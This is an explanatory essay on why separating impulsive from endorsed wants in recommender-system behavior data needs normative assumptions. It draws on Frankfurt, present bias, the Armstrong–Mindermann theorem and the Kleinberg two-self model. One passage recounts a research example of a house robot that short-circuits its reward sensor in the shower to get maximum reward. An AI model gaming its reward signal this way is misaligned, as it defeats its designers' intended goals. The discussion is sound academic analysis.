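# Why Separating Impulsive from Endorsed Wants in Behavior Data Requires Normative Assumptions

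## What it means to call a click a lapse

Recommender systems, which choose the video, post or product a person sees next, learn what people want mostly from records of what they do. This works well for many purposes, but people often do things they would rather not do, and the records include those actions along with all the others. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied how to tell such actions from the rest, and what assumptions that requires.

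*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or she may be hoping he will move the bowl to the other end of the room. He sees an empty bowl either way. With salad he could refill without much worry, but he would be relying on what he already knew about salad rather than on the empty bowl. Such knowledge also doesn't apply to every guest, since some people have trouble stopping when they eat nuts and others don't.

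The operator of a video feed is in the same position as the host. A user opens the app at eleven to watch one clip and is still there at one in the morning. The operator has *behavior data*, a record of what the person did and in what situation, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. He can see from it that the session was long, but not whether the user was glad of it.

Platforms earn money from attention, but Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave this incentive out of their model. Their platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and it still goes wrong because it treats long sessions as evidence of happy users. A volunteer who wrote a browser plugin to re-rank the feed for the user's own good would face the same problem, because a plugin with only activity data would have to promote whatever kept the user engaged. Platform operators also know less about what they offer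 than a host who serves potato chips and knows roughly what is in them. New kinds of online content appear every day, and the operator has little or no information about how they affect the people who watch them.

The rule behind the host's second bowl is *revealed preference*, the idea that what people choose is what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a radical form of it in 1938, defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory. In the simplest version, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she ever picks X from a menu that also contains Y.

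Taken as a definition, the rule makes lapses impossible. If wanting the next video just means choosing it, nobody can choose a video she does not want, and a user's complaint that she never wanted to watch so many makes no sense. The philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, he held that someone who is able to do what she thinks she ought to do, but does something else, does not really think she ought to do it. Few people will find this convincing, because most have done things they sincerely thought they shouldn't, such as staying up too late.

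Revealed preference is much more reasonable as a rule of thumb for reading evidence. Choices are usually good evidence of wants, and the rule can still be useful if it sometimes fails. Calling a click a lapse means claiming that the rule failed for that click, which requires some standard other than the click itself.

### Wanting to be moved by a want

The best-known candidate for that standard comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt starts with *first-order desires*, which are desires to do or not to do something, such as to watch the next clip or to go to sleep. A person usually has several at once, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves her to act her *will*. People also have *second-order desires*, which are desires to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.

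A person can have a second-order desire, that is, want to have a certain desire, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt therefore uses a narrower term, *second-order volition*, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. For example, a man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

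An *endorsed want* is a want of this narrower sort, one that the person, on reflection, wants to act on. A *lapse* is an action that goes against the person's endorsed wants, usually from impulse. The words "on reflection" ask for slightly more than Frankfurt did, since he allowed that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. (His critics doubt that going up a level helps at all; Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just one more desire, with no special authority of its own.)

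Frankfurt compared addicts who share the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The same comparison can be made between people watching videos at one in the morning. The unwilling viewer hates the habit and has tried everything to break it, but taps "next" anyway. The willing viewer is delighted with the habit and would be sorry if the urge weakened. A third viewer, whom Frankfurt would call a *wanton*, has never considered whether she wants to be moved by this urge and follows whichever urge is strongest. Suppose all three tap on the same videos at the same times. The unwilling viewer's taps are lapses. The willing viewer's taps express an endorsed want, even though she would have found it just as hard to stop. The wanton's taps are neither, because she has no endorsed wants for them to express or go against.

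Someone who has conflicting second-order desires and has never resolved the conflict is in a similar position. Frankfurt thought such a person was in danger of having no second-order volition. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete *labeling* of the data, which marks each click as "lapse" or "endorsed", because some clicks may be neither.

The way a person clicks is little help in telling whether the click is a lapse. Frankfurt points out that some people who want to be kind are kind without any forethought or effort, so people can act on an endorsed want with little thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of the opposite case, in which a diner at a college's High Table gives in to temptation and takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert cut into one per person, calmly and even with finesse. Similarly, an absent-minded click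 may be what a user wants from an evening off, while a slow, deliberate one may be a lapse. An endorsed want also doesn't have to be improving, since a person can wholeheartedly want to spend Sunday on trash television.

### Clicks that only look like lapses

Suppose a user decides on Monday to watch only lectures this week, and her record for Thursday contains two hours of football. That could be a lapse, but there are other explanations.

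She may have changed her mind. If by Thursday she no longer cares about the lectures, Monday's plan doesn't bind her. In a lapse, she still has the endorsed want but acts against it. The distinction is blurry in practice. Someone who "changes her mind" every night at eleven and changes it back every morning at eight looks a lot like someone who lapses every night.

Or she may have made a mistake of fact. Many wants depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. A user who clicks on a video with "lecture" in the title and gets football has acted on the want she endorses, but the title misled her. If the title were corrected, she would stop clicking. A lapse, by contrast, can persist even with full information. The philosopher Donald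 Davidson included something like this in his definition of weak-willed action, in which the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The user with the mistitled video never made that judgment. Davidson's definition is narrower than "lapse", though. The party guest who empties the bowl before she notices is hardly acting against a judgment she has in mind at the time, but eating the last handful may still go against what she wants on reflection.

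She may also have chosen between two wants and endorsed both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Jimmy who picks chocolate mousse over dry Wheaties although he judges the cereal healthier. His choice isn't a lapse, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall, even taking health into account. Likewise, a user who gives up two hours of lectures to watch the cup final with her brother has traded one thing she values for another, and she may feel a pang about it without having lapsed. Designers could easily misjudge this case because lectures look like something people ought to want. If they count every skipped lecture as a lapse, they replace her ranking with their own.

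### Present bias

Economists have a compact description of one common source of lapses. In 1999 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrated it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, they wrote, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours. When April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off. The name for this is *present bias*: extra weight on the present, written as a factor beta below 1 that shrinks everything later. In symbols, a person at time *t* values what lies ahead of her at

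U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + …]

where each *u* is how good or bad that period is for her. Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting, which shrinks the future by the same proportion for every further day of delay. Beta (β) applies once, to everything that is not now. When beta is 1, only ordinary discounting remains.

Suppose a late video gives a viewer pleasure worth 6 tonight and tiredness worth −8 tomorrow. Let beta be 0.7, and set delta to 1 to leave out ordinary discounting. Tonight the pleasure counts in full and the tiredness counts for 0.7 × −8 = −5.6. The total is 0.4, so she watches. Yesterday both were in the future, so she would have discounted both. The total would have been 4.2 − 5.6 = −1.4, and she would have decided not to watch. Her choice changes because the pleasure is now immediate while the tiredness is still in the future, not because the video or her knowledge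 of it has changed.

Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal. A second viewer, with no present bias, discounts by a steady 0.7 per day. Tonight her sum is the same, 6 − 5.6 = 0.4, and she watches. Yesterday she would have discounted the pleasure once and the tiredness twice, which gives 4.2 − 3.92 = 0.28, so she would have agreed in advance to watch. Both viewers click, but only the present-biased one would have objected the day before.

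Nobody discounts that steeply. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate in *Present Bias* that even a steady discount rate of 1 percent per day would shrink the weight of anything a year away to 0.026. But to rule out the steadily impatient viewer on these grounds, an observer has to know something about how people value next year, which tonight's click doesn't show.

The sums also don't settle which self is right. O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the earlier self. They recommend judging a person's welfare from a long-run perspective, with beta set to 1, which gives the video a value of 6 − 8 = −2, but they add that economists have not agreed on any criterion. Calling tonight's click a lapse means taking the earlier self's side. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar choice in their *two-self model*, in which an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one person's choices. They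 count the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

People also differ in how well they foresee their lapses. A *sophisticated* person predicts them correctly, and a *naive* person expects none. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, express this with a second number, the beta that a person believes her future selves will have. For a sophisticated person it equals her true beta, and for a fully naive one it is 1. A sophisticated viewer with a beta of 0.7 could have worked out yesterday that she would watch tonight, and she might have deleted the app. A naive viewer with the same beta would have predicted tonight's choice from 6 − 8 = −2 and left the app alone. A partially naive viewer who believes her beta will be 0.8 expects some temptation but wrongly predicts that she will refuse, since 6 − 6.4 is below zero. If none of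 these viewers could bind herself yesterday, they all watch tonight and leave the same click in the record.

The timing of a person's choices may not reveal whether she is present-biased. Heidhues and Strack studied a person who has to finish a task before a deadline and an observer who knows the exact probability that she finishes in each period. Suppose that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, and the person is either sophisticated or fully naive. If the observer assumes nothing about how the task's costs and benefits vary from day to day, the pattern fits every value of beta, including 1, which means no present bias. A feed operator records much more than when someone finishes a task, but it is unclear whether anything in that record could show which clicks were lapses.

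## Why behavior alone fits every labeling of the clicks

No one can tell from the record which clicks were lapses, no matter how long it gets. This follows from a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were working on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. Most methods in that field assume that people choose optimally, apart from some random noise. But many human mistakes are systematic, and the existing methods handled only a few specific biases. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is can learn nothing about her wants unless he assumes something about her that he can't learn by watching.

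### Policies, planners and reward functions

In their setup, a person passes through a series of situations and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. Her *policy*, written π, is the rule that determines what she does in every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so "eleven at night, six clips in, on the day she resolved to quit" is a separate situation.

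Real behavior data covers only the situations that came up. But Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the person's whole policy, including what she would have done in situations that never arose. He can already predict her perfectly, so he can't learn anything more by watching her.

He doesn't have her *reward function*, R, which assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much she wants it. For labeling clicks, R represents her endorsed wants. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and all of her biases and errors belong to the planner. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a present-biased planner may return a different policy for the same reward function. A *decomposition* of her policy, π, is a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

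The observer knows π and wants to find R. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and wanting to find the first one. The first could be any number except zero, as long as nothing else restricts the second.

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the *indifferent planner* and describe the proof as trivial. Suppose R describes a user who hates videos and wants only to sleep. A planner that returns "watch clips until one in the morning" for every reward function returns it for this one too.

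The indifferent planner makes a person's actions independent of her wants, which may seem unrealistic. An observer who rejects it for that reason is relying on a belief about people that he didn't get from her clicks. Rejecting it wouldn't help him much anyway, because less peculiar planners can also make every labeling fit her clicks.

The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. For a perfectly rational planner facing one choice at a time, that reward function gives the highest number to whatever the person did. So an observer who assumes that users never lapse will not find contrary evidence either. If a user sets a screen-time limit at noon and overrides it at eleven, the observer can conclude that she wanted to do each when she did it.

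### Counting the labelings

Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for reward functions, not labels. The following corollary isn't in their paper but takes only a few lines to derive.

We can treat each click as a single choice between at least two options, one of which may be closing the app. The reward of each option includes its later effects, such as tiredness the next day, and a click is a lapse if another option had a higher reward. For any set of clicks, we can define a reward function that makes those clicks lapses and the rest not. For each click in the set, the option she chose gets a reward of 0 and every other option gets 1. For each click outside the set, the option she chose gets 1 and the others get 0. By Theorem 1, some planner turns this reward function into exactly what she did.

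Another planner that fits the behavior returns the highest-reward option in situations outside the set and the lowest-reward option in situations inside it. Unlike the indifferent planner, it responds to her wants, since a different reward function would lead to different behavior. It describes someone who is sensible at some times and self-defeating at others, which is roughly how many people would describe themselves.

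Each click can be in the set or out of it, so *n* clicks allow 2ⁿ labelings. Twenty clicks, which a heavy user can easily make in an evening, allow 1,048,576. All of them fit the data perfectly. (A third label for clicks that are neither lapses nor endorsed would make the number larger still.)

Consider a user who reads an article each morning and watches clips each evening, and who could have done either at both times. There are two habits to label, so there are four labelings:

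| Lapses | What she wants | What her planner returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | Articles in the morning, clips in the evening | The better option at both times |
| Evening clips | Articles at both times | The better option in the morning, the worse one in the evening |
| Morning articles | Clips at both times | The worse option in the morning, the better one in the evening |
| Both habits | Clips in the morning, articles in the evening | The worse option at both times |

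Most people would probably guess that any lapses are the evening clips. She means to read, but by evening she is tired and gives in. The articles could also be the lapse, if she has never cared about the news, reads it out of a sense of duty she wishes she didn't feel, and doesn't regret the clips. Even the last row could describe a real person, who would like easy mornings and serious evenings but is too anxious about work to relax before nine and too tired to concentrate after dinner.

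The record is the same in all four cases, but an operator who wanted to help would leave the feed alone in one of them. In the others, he would replace the clips, replace the articles, or swap the two.

He might require her wants to be stable, so that she wants the same thing in the morning and the evening. This eliminates two of the rows. Exactly one habit is a lapse in each remaining row, but the two rows differ on which, and he can't tell which row is correct. The requirement is also doubtful, because plenty of people really do want news in the morning and rest in the evening.

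### Why more observation does not help

A second year of morning and evening clicks can't narrow down the possible decompositions. The operator would learn more about the user's policy, but the theorem holds even if he already knows the whole policy.

Experiments run into the same difficulty. Suppose the operator turns off autoplay for a month and the user watches half as many clips. He may conclude that autoplay was causing lapses. A colleague may conclude that the nuisance of tapping each time kept her from clips she wanted. Her behavior with and without autoplay is part of one policy, and each man can decompose that policy to fit his conclusion.

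This ambiguity is worse than usual in the field. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review the economic and machine-learning work on inferring wants from sequences of choices. Both literatures mostly assume that people maximize their expected reward. Even with that assumption, more than one reward function fits the choices. One that always fits sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability.

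Suppose that at eleven at night a user watches another clip 80 percent of the time and stops 20 percent of the time. In the standard models, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which is the reward now plus the value of whatever the action leads to later. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, the rewards are about −0.22 for watching and −1.61 for stopping, and their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2. The later value is zero because these models value a future situation at the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its options. With these rewards the exponentials are probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a formal proof that the logarithm is a valid solution.

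This estimator is not a good measure of what people want. It gives the highest reward to whatever the user does most often, so a compulsive habit scores higher than an occasional pleasure. It is a numerical version of the host's rule about the empty bowl. Rawat and Rust call it trivial and point out that it fits observed behavior perfectly but still differs from the true reward.

The logarithm is one of many reward functions that fit the behavior. We could add a bonus to the user's reward each time she enters some situation and subtract it when she leaves, adjusting for discounting. The bonuses and deductions cancel out over time, so a rational user would behave as before, even though her rewards are different. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on her behavior in a fixed environment removes this ambiguity.

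If the user is rational, however, an observer can get around this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that the observer can determine her rewards up to a constant by seeing her act in two environments that work differently enough. Alternatively, the observer can assume the reward of one action in every situation. In a study of serialized fiction that they describe, the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. For a video feed, the same assumption would mean that closing the app is worth as much at noon as at one in the morning to someone who gets up at six. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly while the estimated rewards are false.

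These remedies depend on knowing how the person gets from her wants to her actions. Without that knowledge, a second environment just adds more behavior to explain. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

Finer measurements of her choices don't remove the problem either. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studied the comparisons that people make when they rate pairs of AI outputs, and modeled the log-odds of a choice as

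default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers things like habit and the order of the options. Apply this to a user who continues to the next clip 60 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. She may be paying full attention (1), with no default, and slightly prefer to continue, by 0.4. Or she may prefer to stop, by a full 1.0, while autoplay supplies a default of 1.4 in the other direction. Both give 0.4. Xing proves that passive choices cannot separate value, attention and defaults without further restrictions, and that a more flexible model or more data would not change this.

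Xing did find that response times and eye movements carry information that the choices themselves lack. A feed operator could record how long a user hesitates before tapping. But hesitation is also behavior, so Theorem 1 covers it as well, and he would have to assume something about what it means, since a slow click can be a lapse too. (Looking inside the process that produces the choices might reveal more, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest with an example of two poker-playing algorithms.)

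A machine can learn from enough examples how wants turn into actions, if someone supplies the wants. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behavior paired with known rewards. It learned to infer the goals of even very poor demonstrations of robot tasks about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The experimenters knew the goals of these tasks because they chose them, but nobody has a comparable record of which sessions a user wanted. Someone would have to decide that for each session in the training data, and that decision would introduce the normative assumption.

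### Why simplicity does not help

This may sound like a problem scientists already handle. Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many theories, and scientists choose among them mostly by preferring simple ones.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example from prediction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it maps 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that match the three observations, and they are evenly split among all nineteen possible answers. Nearly everyone still guesses 0, because "leave the number alone" is the simplest rule that fits. Learning needs some bias of this kind, because without one no method of prediction does better than chance across all the possibilities.

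One might hope that the same bias would pick out a sensible decomposition of a user's clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. These three decompositions come out at or very near the minimum:

- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner is the indifferent one. The user wants nothing, and her clicks serve no want at all.
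- The reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner returns the action with the highest reward. She endorses every click.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner returns the action with the lowest reward. Every click is the worst choice she could have made.

Running the simplest decomposition's planner on its reward function produces her policy. Once a program has her policy, it needs only a few more lines to build any of the three decompositions above, so each of them is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

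An operator who chose the simplest labeling could therefore easily conclude that a user wanted everything she clicked on, an assumption already built into many feeds.

Any decomposition that fits the behavior still fits if every reward is reversed and the planner is replaced with one that reverses its input before doing what the old planner did, because the two reversals cancel out. This adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed decomposition is about as simple as the original. If each click was a choice between two options with different rewards, every label flips. In the table above, the reader who lapses in the evening becomes one who lapses in the morning, and the user who never lapses becomes one who always does.

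Two decompositions that are about equally simple can still differ slightly in program length. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits would favor one decomposition over its opposite by about a thousand to one. But the sensible decomposition isn't necessarily the shorter one, because which is shorter depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the user.

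### What is proved and what is argued

Theorem 1 holds without conditions beyond the basic setup. The results about simplicity also require a "reasonable" language, one in which those few extra lines are in fact few. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. One could make the sensible decomposition the simplest by designing a language that writes it as "0" and every rival in a million characters. But the designer would already have to know which decomposition was sensible. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about prediction, where almost any preference among hypotheses can pass for a preference for simplicity if one chooses the language to suit it.

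Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture (Conjecture 9), and argue informally, that any sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the three silly ones. A sensible decomposition has to describe a person's biases in great detail, which the silly ones don't do. For example, it has to specify how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. For a video feed, it would need to specify how much a late hour weakens this user's resolve and whether Fridays are different. People also disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a sensible decomposition seems to depend on choices that the behavior doesn't determine.

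These arguments leave open the possibility that the shortest program that reproduces a user's behavior first computes her real wants and biases, however complex those are. In that case the sensible decomposition would be as simple as any other, and the silly ones would contain it. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that no short program gets from behavior to biases. Their evidence, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

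Whether the conjecture is true matters little for labeling. If it is false, the sensible decomposition is among the simplest, but so are the other three and the sensible one's mirror image. Simplicity would no longer count against the right answer, but it still wouldn't be enough to identify it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure also counts running time, although for two of the three decompositions they have to let the planner read the reward function's code. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three decompositions, but someone could still treat the user as wanting nothing in the mornings and endorsing everything in the evenings. That interpretation is no more sensible, and it might well meet the requirement.

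### Other people and other sciences

People work out what others want all the time, which might seem to show that this argument is wrong. For example, a woman comes home at one in the morning, finds her flatmate watching his thirtieth clip, and correctly concludes that he meant to go to bed hours ago. Other people would probably agree with her.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people agree about each other's wants, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. The woman assumes that people need sleep, that they seldom want thirty of anything, and that slumping is a bad sign. A visitor without those assumptions would see a man watching clips but wouldn't see that he has lapsed, even if the lapse seems obvious to the woman.

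She may have learned them from years of living with people, but to learn that slumping goes with lapsing, she would first have had to recognize some lapses. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar argument about prediction in general. Experience can't be the ultimate source of the biases that learning needs, because learning which biases to have is itself a learning problem, and the same goes for evolution.

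It is also hard to measure how well people judge each other's wants in everyday life, because those judgments are usually checked against other judgments about wants, while a prediction can be checked against what the person does. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a post that follows up the paper, distinguishes attributing preferences from predicting behavior by their purpose. When people attribute preferences in the sense that matters here, they are trying to find out what would satisfy someone rather than what she will do, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

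A philosopher of science might object that all theories are underdetermined by evidence, so this case deserves no special worry. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another follow-up post, responds to this objection with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations say it should go. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but this hardly matters, because an engineer would build the same satellite with either of them.

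Two decompositions of a user's behavior can also agree on every prediction and still lead an operator to build different feeds. A commenter on the post gives the example of a machine that infers that people really want heroin, because they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it. The machine then treats their current abstinence as an error. The same reasoning applies to someone who has never installed a video app. If she would watch for two hours a day once she had it, an operator could conclude that she wants the app and that not installing it is an error.

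### How bad a wrong guess can be

There is a limit to how well an operator can play it safe when he can't find out what the user wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for machines whose reward signal may be false. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any kind of error is possible, the shower reward could be false and the robot should be baking cakes, or the reward for cakes could be the false one.

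They measure failure by *regret*, how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would. They prove that if every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to human wants, arguing that not knowing someone's reward function is like seeing it through a channel that could distort it in any way.

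The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite, which swaps good and bad, so a policy loses under one whatever it gains under the other. Suppose the operator has to fill ten evenings with either articles or clips, and the user gets 1 for each evening he guesses right and 0 otherwise. If he shows clips on *k* evenings, his regret is *k* if she wanted articles and 10 − *k* if she wanted clips. The larger of these is always at least 5, which is half the maximum possible regret. He can limit his regret to 5 by showing clips on half of the evenings, but then he is certain to be wrong on five of them.

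This worst-case bound doesn't mean that real platforms serve people half as badly as possible, and an operator who can rule out some reward functions may do much better. Everitt and colleagues get positive results only by assuming that certain states are free of corruption and that a limited number of the others are corrupt. For a feed, the operator would need to know that certain sessions are free of lapses and that the number of lapses in the rest is limited, and he can't learn either from the clicks.

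## Two users with the same sessions and different wants

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, including ones nobody would seriously attribute to a person. But suppose an operator knows roughly how people lapse on his feed: each item leads them on to the next, and they stay longer than they meant to. Even if this holds for every user, he can still get identical records from a user who wanted nearly everything she watched and a user who wanted very little of it.

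### The two-self model

Kleinberg and colleagues built their two-self model for this situation. A person watches a feed one item at a time. Her reflective self, which they call system 2, thinks ahead, while her impulsive self, system 1, only reacts to the item in front of her. Four numbers describe how she and the content interact:

- *p* is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self onward. When that happens, she goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*.
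- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from any further items in that session. A high *q* means that the content has a long *span*.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time it takes to watch one item.

A session has two parts. In the first, her reflective self still wants more, so she stays whether or not the items also pull her impulsive self. The number of items in this part is *geometric*, meaning it is distributed like the number of coin tosses up to and including the first tails, where heads has probability *q*. Its average is 1/(1 − q). She gains v − W on each item, because she gives up W to watch it.

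In the second part, her reflective self wants to stop, but she can't leave until an item fails to pull her impulsive self. If the last item she wanted doesn't pull her, she leaves at once and the second part is empty. If it does, she watches another item, which may also pull her. This part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. These items are her lapses. She gets nothing from them and loses W on each.

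Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it doesn't open it if the expected utility is negative. It decides knowing how the impulsive self will behave, so the users in this model are sophisticated.

If *p* is zero, the second term in each formula disappears, and for a given *v*, longer sessions mean happier users. If *p* is above zero, a long session could come from a high *q*, which is good for the user, or from a high *p*, which is bad for her. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform can't distinguish the two from what the user does during the session unless it already knows something about *p*, *q* and *v*.

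### User A and User B

Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so the ambiguity is worse than the formula for the average suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from a step in one of their proofs. The length of a session is the sum of two independent geometric random variables, minus one because the second part of the session can be empty, while a geometric variable is always at least 1. One variable depends only on *q*, and the other depends only on *p* in the same way, so swapping *p* and *q* just changes the order of the two terms in the sum.

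Consider two invented users for whom an item is worth 6 and the time it takes is worth 1:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she still wants more (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an item pulls her onward (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items she wanted, on average | 10 | 2 |
| Items she watched after she had had enough | 1 | 9 |
| Average session length | 11 | 11 |
| Expected utility | 49 | 1 |

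User A gains 5 on each of ten items and loses 1 on the eleventh, for a net gain of 49. User B gains 5 on each of two items and loses 1 on each of nine, for a net gain of 1. Both net gains are positive, so both users open the app.

The two users have the same distribution of items per session. Exactly two items appear in 7 percent of each user's sessions. User A wanted both items in 4.5 percent of her sessions, and in another 2.5 percent she wanted one and went on to a second on impulse. For User B, these two percentages are reversed. With a million sessions from each user, the operator could estimate the shared distribution very accurately, but he still couldn't use it to tell the two users apart.

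In the model, lapses can occur only at the end of a session, so a session of eleven items has 11 possible labelings instead of the 2,048 that Theorem 1 allows. But the operator needs *p* and *q* to know which of the 11 are likely. In sessions of exactly eleven items, User A wanted 9.8 on average and User B wanted 2.2.

A swap produces the same record only if both users would still open the app. If each item were worth 5 instead of 6, User B's expected utility would be −1 and she would stay away, so an operator who knew that items were worth 5 could rule out User B. But the operator can't infer *v* from session lengths either. A third user could have User A's *p* and *q* but get only 1.2 from each item. Her sessions would look the same, and she would want ten of the eleven items, but her expected utility would be 1, the same as User B's. An operator who labeled her clicks correctly still wouldn't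 know how little she gets from them.

The exact swap also depends on how the reflective self loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a second version of the model in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it. The reflective self then wants to leave at a definite point, and no session ends before that. An operator who knew that interest faded like this could infer *p* from how much session lengths vary beyond that point. But if the point itself varied from one evening to the next, as it probably would for most people, the same sessions could again fit different wants.

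Users A and B can be the same person at different times. In a variant of the model by Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, the reflective self decides whether to engage and the impulsive self determines for how long. One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. A long run of those songs is bad for her while she works but is what she wants when she relaxes later. An operator who found out what kind of user she was in the morning could still be wrong about what she wants in the evening. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots, where a long conversation may be good for a student who is trying to learn something and bad for an engineer who wanted a quick answer.

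### When longer sessions are a good sign

An operator who can't observe utility will probably choose content by testing what lengthens sessions. How much harm this does depends on what content is available. Kleinberg and colleagues call the available combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* the *content manifold* and compare the point on it that maximizes session length with the point that maximizes utility.

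Their Theorem 4.1 states that if one of the two points is strictly better for session length and the other is strictly better for utility, then the content that maximizes session length either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item. To prove this, suppose that this content isn't more moreish. Then the extra length must come from a higher *q*. A higher *q* would make the user better off if each item were worth as much as before, but she is worse off, so each item must be worth less.

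User B illustrates the first reason. Suppose she starts with content that has no moreishness. She watches two items on average and her utility is 10. As the operator raises *p*, her sessions lengthen to an average of 12 items at a *p* of 10/11, or about 0.91, while her utility falls to zero. If he raises *p* further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes session length always leaves the user with zero utility. At a *p* of 0.9, User B is very close to quitting, while User A would keep using the app until *p* reached about 0.98. The operator can't see this difference in their session lengths.

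The second reason applies even without lapses. In a summary of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video might solve her problem, while a series of confusing ones would keep her watching longer and leave her worse off. Suppose *p* is zero and *W* is 1. A clear video worth 20 gives her a utility of 19, while a series that averages five videos, each worth 3, gives her 10. She endorses every click in both cases, since each confusing video is still worth more to her than stopping. So an operator who removed every lapse from his data could still be misled by session length.

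Content can be both more moreish and more valuable. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and an item is worth 3 + 2*p*, so value rises with moreishness. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the average session grows from two items to three and utility rises from 4 to 5. As *p* rises further, sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero when the average session is about nine and a half items. An operator who tracked only session length would see steady improvement.

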